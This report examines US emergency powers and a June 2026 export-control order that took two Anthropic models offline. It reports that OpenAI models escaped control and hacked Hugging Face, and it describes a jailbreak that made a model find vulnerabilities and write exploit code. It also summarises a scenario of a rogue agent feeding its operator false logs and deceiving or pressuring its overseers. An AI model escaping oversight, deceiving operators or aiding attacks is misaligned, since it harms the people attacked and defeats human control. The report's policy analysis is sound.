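# Emergency powers to shut down a technology quickly, and whether they reach deployed AI systems

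## What emergency powers are and why legislatures are slower

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets an executive branch official act at once, without new legislation and usually without prior notice or a hearing. Governments want such powers for cases where the ordinary process would take too long, such as when a widely used technology turns out to be doing serious harm and officials have hours or perhaps days to stop it. In the United States, officials can ask Congress for a new law or look for a power that an earlier Congress granted. Neither route is obviously good for artificial intelligence. The Constitution and Congress's own rules make legislating slow, and Congress wrote most of the emergency statutes decades before any company offered an AI model to the public.

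What it takes to stop an AI system also depends on where the system runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. If the provider stops answering requests, the model is gone for everyone, so an order to one company can do the whole job. With an open-weight model the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run a copy. An order to that developer could take down its download page and its own hosted version. It would do nothing about the copies already on other people's machines, many of them abroad, and the government would have to find each operator separately. (A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model creates much the same problem.)

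### How a bill becomes law, and where it stops

If Congress itself wanted to order companies to withdraw a certain kind of AI system, its bill would have to get past a series of veto points. A veto point is a stage in lawmaking, such as a committee, a chamber or a presidential signature, at which somebody can stop a measure. A committee chair, for example, can stop a bill by never scheduling it.

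The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill moves through the House. A member introduces the bill, and the Speaker refers it to a committee. Committees receive many more bills than they can work on, so the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. If a majority of the committee approves, the bill goes onto a calendar, where it may sit for the rest of the two-year Congress unless the majority party's leaders want a vote.

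The House can move quickly if its leaders want it to. They can bring up a bill under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Or they can go through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine seats and the minority holds four. The committee proposes terms of debate for the bill, the House adopts them after about an hour, and a simple majority can then pass the bill.

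A hurried bill is most likely to stall in the Senate. The Senate can take up a bill immediately if no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader has to move to proceed to the bill, and senators can debate first that motion and then the bill itself without limit. If opponents refuse to let debate end (a filibuster), supporters can limit it through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), no more than 30 hours of consideration remain. Opponents can force supporters to do this twice, once on the motion to proceed and once on the bill. The two rounds take four session days plus up to 60 hours, so a bill with 60 firm supporters can still need about a week of Senate time, and opponents can block a bill that has only 59.

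Both chambers must then agree on identical text, which may require trading amendments or appointing a joint committee to negotiate. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote of those voting in each chamber, but rarely does.

Passing a law will not get much easier soon. Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 midterms but remain four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and their choice on December 1 to keep Chuck Schumer as leader leaves the filibuster in place for the new Congress, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Donald Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. A bipartisan proposal would cut the time allowed after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, but it needs 67 votes.

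In some crises, Congress has passed laws within days, but it moves that fast when almost nobody objects. A bill to switch off a product that companies sell and people rely on will probably have opponents, who can object at any of half a dozen points in the legislative process.

### Where emergency power comes from

Elizabeth Goitein directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. She criticizes how presidents have used emergency powers but accepts the basic case for having them. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) argues that existing law may not fit a sudden crisis and that a deliberative body with two chambers cannot always respond fast enough. Emergency powers give the president extra authority until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to act.

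Some of these powers are always available because Congress has passed standalone laws for particular kinds of emergency, which officials can use as soon as the legal conditions are met. Goitein's examples are the Insurrection Act, which lets the president deploy federal troops at home, and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Civilian standing powers matter more for AI. An aviation regulator uses such a power when it grounds an aircraft type, as does the Commerce Department when it tells a company that it needs a licence to export a product.

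Other powers become available only when the president declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs these powers, and it grew out of what a Senate committee discovered in the early 1970s. The committee set out to study the only national emergency known to be in force, which Harry Truman had declared in 1950, but it found four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The other three concerned a banking crisis, a postal strike, and currency and trade controls. The committee also found that presidents had more than 450 emergency powers and had been using them without any check for over 30 years, according to a later Senate report.

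The 1976 Act ended the old emergencies and set a procedure for new ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, the president must formally declare the emergency and specify which statutory powers he intends to use. Under the Act's text, reprinted in the House rules manual, he must also send the proclamation to Congress immediately, and the emergency powers have no effect until he specifically declares an emergency. He largely decides what counts as one. Goitein counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration can make available, including powers to close or take over communications facilities, freeze assets and control domestic transportation.

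Declaring a national emergency is easy. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term, by Goitein's count, while Joe Biden declared eleven in four years. She regards most of the nine as ways around Congress, though one can dispute her judgment of particular cases.

Finding a power that fits is harder, because a declaration makes available only the powers that the 137 provisions already grant. In 2025 Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of Washington's police beyond a 30-day legal limit, but Goitein points out that none of the provisions gives a president any authority over that force. Biden had a similar problem after he relied on an emergency statute in 2022 to forgive student debt. The Supreme Court decided that the statute allowed only smaller changes to repayment terms. Courts would read the statute behind an order against an AI company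 in the same way, and might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for action of vast economic or political significance.

The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, but presidents have often claimed that some are inherent in the office. The best-known test of that claim came in 1952.

### The steel seizure of 1952

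During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on a new contract. On April 4, 1952, the union gave notice of a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops, since nearly all weapons need steel. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer did so immediately and told the companies' presidents to keep managing them for the government.

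Justice Hugo Black described what happened next in his opinion for the Supreme Court (FindLaw, 2024). Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge forbade Sawyer to continue the seizure, and the court of appeals suspended that injunction the same day. On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to take the case without waiting for a full trial. It heard argument on May 12 and 13 and ruled on June 2 (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 1952). Truman lost by six votes to three (Annenberg Classroom).

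That was fast for a wartime case about a whole industry, but the ruling still came 55 days after the order. The companies won one injunction in the meantime, but the appeal court stayed it, so it gave them no relief. An AI company that received an unlawful shutdown order might have a good case and still lose two months of business. The same delay would help a government that needed only a few weeks to contain a real danger.

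Black reasoned that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes and had voted it down. The need for speed did not excuse Truman from using the powers that Congress had provided.

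Courts and lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had once advised a president himself. Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then "at its maximum", because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
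- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress may not control the subject at all.

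Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already enacted three sets of rules for taking private plants and Truman had followed none of them. The same categories would apply to an order to shut down an AI model. The president's position would be strong if a statute plainly covered the model, but as weak as Truman's if the order meant ignoring an exception that Congress had written into the statute.

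Jackson did not think this left the country defenseless, because Congress could pass emergency powers in advance and let them lie dormant. It had done so often. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 such grants. Jackson worried about who would control these powers. He suspected the framers knew that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's Weimar constitution had let its president suspend basic rights, and governments there did so more than 250 times in 13 years, before Hitler had the rights suspended for good. Britain had also given its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if somebody other than the executive controls them.

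### *Chadha* and the difficulty of ending an emergency

Congress had a tool for that purpose, the legislative veto. It let Congress delegate broad powers to the executive while reserving the right to cancel particular uses of them by a vote of one or both chambers, without passing a law. A case unrelated to emergencies ended the practice.

Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge found that deportation would cause him extreme hardship and suspended it. Under the immigration statute either chamber of Congress could overrule such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did, for Chadha and five others. A subcommittee chairman introduced the resolution on December 12. The House passed it four days later, with no debate, no recorded vote and no printed text for members to read.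 (A legislature can evidently be quick when it skips most of its own procedure.)

In the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chief Justice Warren Burger and five colleagues held that the House could not, by its own vote, require the attorney general to deport a man he had decided to let stay. Without the statute's veto clause, Congress could have required the deportation only by passing a law. The House's vote was therefore legislative in purpose and effect, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. Once Congress delegates a decision, it must abide by that delegation until it changes the law.

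In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Justice Powell agreed that Chadha should win but was uneasy about how broad the ruling was. He observed that Congress had put legislative vetoes into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s and clearly saw them as essential to controlling the powers it delegated.

The National Emergencies Act was one of those statutes. In its 1976 form, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the president. *Chadha* requires both steps. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, a change recorded in the US Code note on govinfo. A joint resolution goes to the president like any bill.

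Under the original Act, majorities in both chambers could end an emergency even if the president wanted it to continue. Since the amendment, the president can veto their resolution, and if every member votes he needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives on his side to keep the emergency going. This makes it hard to accept the argument of Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, that it made little practical difference. He told the Senate that such a disagreement would lead to an impasse under either form of resolution.

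Congress did keep a fast track for ending emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, the full chamber has three more to vote, and the other chamber then has the same 18 days. The procedure is meant to let a simple majority reach a final vote without a filibuster. But the Act doesn't explicitly provide a way to enforce its deadlines, and by February 2025 only one of the 16 resolutions members had introduced had become law.

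The president can also end an emergency himself, and it lapses after a year if he does not renew it. Powers that need no emergency declaration are no easier for Congress to take back, because a bill to repeal or narrow a statute needs the president's signature or a veto override too. A company whose AI model the president had ordered offline would do better to persuade him or a judge than to wait for Congress.

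## Four views on who should be able to switch off AI, and how fast

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, to stop letting foreign nationals use two of its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Much of the current argument about emergency powers over AI stems from that order. Some people think it showed that officials already have the power they need. Others concluded that a proper shutdown law is needed, or that officials should be restrained before they are given more power. A smaller group of researchers thinks people have focused on who gives a shutdown order and neglected whether anyone could carry it out.

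### Officials already have the power

Officials defending what they did in June make this case most directly. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. In July he answered a House committee's questions about the order, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department had used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence from that moment. Kessler said that a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review.

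Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department also doesn't have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and pulled both models within hours. In the Senate, by contrast, determined opponents can delay even a bill with 60 firm supporters for about a week.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, defended the order as a last resort. He said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that users could get around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5, a flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Whoever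 is right about Fable, Sacks's reasoning would apply to any company that kept selling a dangerous model after officials had asked it to stop, because someone has to be able to make it stop quickly.

Kessler also thinks the power is useful even when the government isn't using it. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expects the government to write more rules on model releases, though he told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

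This position is older than the current administration. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* suggested during Joe Biden's presidency that the president could already step in before AI became a threat to national security. Contributors to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offered a more cautious academic defence of emergency measures in general, without focusing on AI, and proposed a test that courts could apply to them. When critics accused them of inviting autocracy, they replied that they had in mind only stable democracies where courts actively review executive action and the measures expire on a set date.

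### A new law should grant the power and set its terms

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want Congress to require kill switches in AI systems because, they say, these systems can "go rogue" and behave very dangerously. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) quotes their reason in order to attack it.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes how models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. "If a human had done the same thing, it would be a felony", it says. The article argues that models will get better at escaping their controls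 as they become more capable, so the means of stopping them should be in place beforehand.

California is moving in the same direction. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September to advance the creation of a kill switch, and in November the state published recommendations that include having the state set baseline safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for companies' risk officers, groups these recommendations with federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. It supports preparing for an emergency but criticizes the proposals for leaving the triggers undefined. It argues that a legislature can authorize a shutdown in one sentence without anybody knowing what evidence would justify one or whether the procedure works.

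Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, reaches the same conclusion by considering the June order rather than runaway models. He thinks the order had a plausible legal framework, although he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. He objects that the government made its decision with no stated standard, on disputed technical facts, and during a feud between the company and the Pentagon. If Washington is going to treat advanced models as national-security assets that it can switch on and off, he argues, Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process".

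Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something like this a few days before the letter reached his company. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process "grounded in technical facts", but said that the June action did not meet that description.

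Supporters of a statute don't all want the same one. Lieu is mainly worried about a system that has escaped its developer's control, and an order to stop one would have to come during the incident. Amodei's test is an outside risk assessment, which could come before a model reaches the public. California would start from general standards that companies must meet. Rozenshtein leaves the standard to Congress.

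Martijn Rasser has worked out the details further than most. He is a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, and in Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, he argues that the government lacked two separate things in June. It had no trusted body to check a security claim, and it had no legal power designed for acting on the result. An evaluator without powers would leave officials reaching for emergency tools that don't fit. Powers without an evaluator would let them issue orders that rest on no tested finding. He wants Congress to create both, and to give the new agency choices other than leaving a model alone or switching it off:

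| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what a misuser could do | Conditional deployment, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a fix |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

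In an acute case, the agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review and could then impose a temporary order. It would need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review the result.

Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that three days would be enough for the agency because it would check one specific claim, such as a reported way around a safeguard, rather than evaluate the whole model. It would compare the claim with results it already had from a routine 30-day review before release. He would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The center has done more than 40 evaluations, but with only about 30 staff and roughly $30 million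 in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

The other objection Rasser expects is that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. He thinks the June order already looked like capture. Amazon reportedly found the flaw in Fable, its chief executive took the matter to the treasury secretary, and the government then acted without any public validation of the claim. Rasser would guard against a repeat with fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified written findings, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He also argues that businesses can plan for a scheduled review, whereas the June shutdown cut off customers around the world for 18 days without warning. He fears that more surprises like that would push customers towards Chinese models.

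### Limits should come before new powers

Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas and is an adjunct fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A month before the Anthropic order, while the White House was considering a compulsory review of models before release, Frazier (2026) argued in *The End of the AI Binary* that the president had no legal basis for one. He argued that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act or related emergency statutes with such reviews in mind. Congress had also held dozens, perhaps hundreds, of hearings on AI since 2022 and had chosen not to legislate. Relying on Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, Frazier concluded that this inaction did not permit the president to act in Congress's place.

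Frazier accepts that the public does not need immediate access to models with very sophisticated hacking abilities, given how poorly hospitals, banks and even the Navy defend their computers. He would support compulsory vetting if Congress enacted it, but he wants the law to include an expiry date and regular reviews, because the threats will change and the rules could easily outlast the reasons for them.

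By October, kill switches were under discussion in Washington and California. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warned that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency had happened. A few days later, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers had left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

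The worry about emergencies that aren't emergencies has a precedent. In 2019, Donald Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Goitein notes that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump himself said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue more broadly that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that presidents can use at will, in a chapter abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

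Juan Londoño, also at Cato, applies this to the events of June in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). In his account, the government restricted models and then allowed them back without the public learning what had made them too dangerous or what had made them safe enough. The executive order had promised a voluntary process, but after Anthropic expanded access to its models, the White House used a power that nobody in the industry had expected it to. Londoño concludes that companies will now treat the voluntary tests as compulsory because they can see what might happen if they refuse.

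He considers this worse than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs, though he is a libertarian and thinks drug-style approval would be a bad way to govern AI. Such a regulator at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and hear appeals, within limits that Congress has set, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. An administration that disliked a company could do the same thing again under export controls or another convenient authority. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, did little to ease that fear when he publicly celebrated the June order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic.

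In a commentary published shortly after the order, a Cato Institute analyst argued that AI tools are a form of speech because they reflect their developers' choices and help users express themselves. The analyst wrote that the law needs more protection against abuse when one official "can silence entire models". On this view, Congress should restrict all the powers that officials could use against AI speech, including export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, likewise argued that guardrails on the government are as urgent as guardrails on the companies.

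People who want strict regulation of AI have to deal with the speech problem too. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at organizations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, examined how a licensing system for models would fare under the Constitution. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), they found that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs.

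### Giving the order may be the easy part

Everything so far assumes that an AI system stops once a valid order exists. That was a fair assumption in June, since both models ran as a service under Anthropic's control and Anthropic complied. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers an AI system that has escaped its operator's control and has to be stopped by cutting its electricity. It concludes that American officials could not do this quickly and lawfully.

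They chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware as their example, rather than the most extreme scenario, because they suppose officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilization were plainly at stake. In the example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which modifies it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. The agent begins breaking into hospitals and utilities while feeding the firm false logs. The government could send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, but the developer controls neither the modified agent nor the machines.

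Colgan and his co-authors expect officials to cut power only after gentler measures have failed. Those measures might fail because, for example, the developer is unwilling or unable to act, or because officials don't agree soon enough that the system is out of control. They argue that these failures shouldn't be treated as independent, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. They criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. But they also count legal uncertainty as an obstacle, along with practical ones such as finding the system and dealing with backup power.

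A kill switch can act on a single chip, a network connection, a user's access or an entire data center. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology stress that the person able to operate it may not work for the company that built the model. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the measure had worked. Blocking a few internet addresses might stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing could require several broader measures at once.

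Some shutdown tools have to be built before an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need. It also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would not run without valid authorization. An emergency statute cannot add that feature to chips that companies have already installed.

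### Where they agree and where they part

These positions are closer than they look. Londoño ends his criticism of the June order by asking Congress for a statutory system with clear criteria, which is close to what Rozenshtein wants. Rasser's deadlines, written findings and court review would address many of Londoño's complaints, although Londoño would probably dislike the compulsory pre-release review that comes with them. Even Kessler expects more rules. Anyone who supports a shutdown power, old or new, can accept the advice from Brown and Georgetown to find out in advance who would carry out an order.

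They disagree more sharply about what officials should do if a dangerous model is running and Congress has not yet passed anything. Kessler would use the powers already available. Frazier was writing about vetting, not shutdowns, but if his argument applies here too, officials may not stretch a statute to fit a case that Congress never considered, however alarming. Precise triggers would make abuse harder and might help officials agree sooner that a system had to be stopped, but they could fail to cover an incident that no one foresaw.

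Four questions of fact and law decide much of this dispute:

- Does existing law reach a deployed AI system? Commerce acted in June as though export controls cover foreign use of a model on American servers. Rozenshtein is unsure that they do, and Frazier doubts that the older emergency statutes can support even a review before release.
- Do courts stop such orders, and soon enough to matter? Londoño sees almost no check on the White House. But an Anthropic customer sued within two weeks of the June order, and a strong speech claim might restrain officials more than he expects.
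- Can legislatures act in time? Rozenshtein, Rasser, Lieu and Frazier all rely on Congress to write a law before the next emergency, whatever they think should be in it. If it can't, officials will be left with the powers that Kessler described.
- Would officials give the order, and would it work? Sacks's account suggests that the government will act when a company refuses to. Colgan and his co-authors doubt that officials would always agree in time, or that the system would stop if they did.

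## The June 2026 export-control order that took two AI models offline

The June order is the best test so far of whether existing law reaches a deployed AI system. It was the first time Washington had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order succeeded in taking the models offline, but the government withdrew it before any court had ruled on it, and a judge might well have found that most of it went beyond what Congress had authorized.

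### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before the release and had approved it (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

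The letter came three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

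The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

The penalties help explain why Anthropic didn't wait for its lawyers to finish arguing. Under the export-control statute, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

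Many of the people who lost access were presumably not the government's intended targets. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked him twelve questions, including what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models could do the same things, and who would decide when access could return. Some news outlets reported around this time that the models were back, and later corrected the reports. The members referred that day to the model's "continued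 unavailability", and both models were still offline on June 24. An Anthropic customer had sued the government on June 23.

Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, with a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos again. So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, while the one built for the public stayed off. That makes some sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model, because they could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

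On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and that he set no criteria for doing so. (Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented the customer who sued.)

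### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that there was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The two sides disagree about how much that mattered.

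The government has never published its evidence. Lutnick formally cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. David Sacks called the flaw grave and the order a last resort. In July, Kessler, the export-control chief, would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. The government may also have feared that a China-linked group could use the flaw to reach Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions this but warns that it depends on anonymous sources.

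Anthropic's account is far more detailed. On the night of the order, the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It then spent two weeks going through the Amazon report with the government. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service gained nothing from Fable that it couldn't already get elsewhere.

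Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, but its claim is specific, outsiders with access to the same report could check it, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. The way the dispute ended also suggests that the flaw was fixable. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says the government's own testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

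I would not conclude from this that officials had nothing to worry about.

Anthropic itself had warned that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, and officials could not know on a Friday afternoon how broad this one was. The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of the flaw's size, but it does not settle whether a short precautionary pause was unreasonable.

### How one letter became a shutdown

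Commerce acted under standing authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act directs the president to control exports of "items", a term that covers commodities, software and technology. Sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under the law, an engineer in California who gives controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office is exporting them to China.

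Commerce usually publishes a list of controlled items, which companies check before they ship. Neither Claude model was on the list. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have added the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The is-informed letter is quicker and relies on a clause that lets Commerce notify companies "individually by specific notice". Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but never to bar every foreigner from a product.

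Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and each has a gap.

One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a single company that it needs a licence. The statute limits these controls to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had complied. Kessler thinks the letter needed no interagency review. Unless some earlier process had identified models like these, it is hard to see how this ground could support the order.

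The other was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). It lets Commerce require a licence, without public comment, for any item under its jurisdiction when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown's lawyers could find no precedent for using the rule regardless of country. The government could answer that online services carry a risk of diversion because a Chinese agency can open an account through a third country. If the provider can't tell who its users are, a ban on Chinese users alone would do little. That is a reasonable argument for a broad order, although Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he feared.

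A company that receives such a letter has fewer ways to challenge it than it would have with an order from most other agencies. In section 4821, Congress exempted official action under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Commerce therefore doesn't have to consult the public first, and a company can't bring the ordinary lawsuit asking a judge to set aside a decision as arbitrary or badly reasoned. Commerce must still offer a hearing before it imposes a civil fine, but a company gets that hearing only after it has allegedly disobeyed. The company's main remaining option is to claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Claims that officials exceeded their powers are usually hard to win, but the June order was unusually vulnerable to one.

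### Is using a hosted model a "release"?

Both grounds require an export. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable, the question travels to a server and the answer travels back, but the model stays where it is. The order applies to that person only if Commerce treats this exchange as sending the model abroad or releasing its technology.

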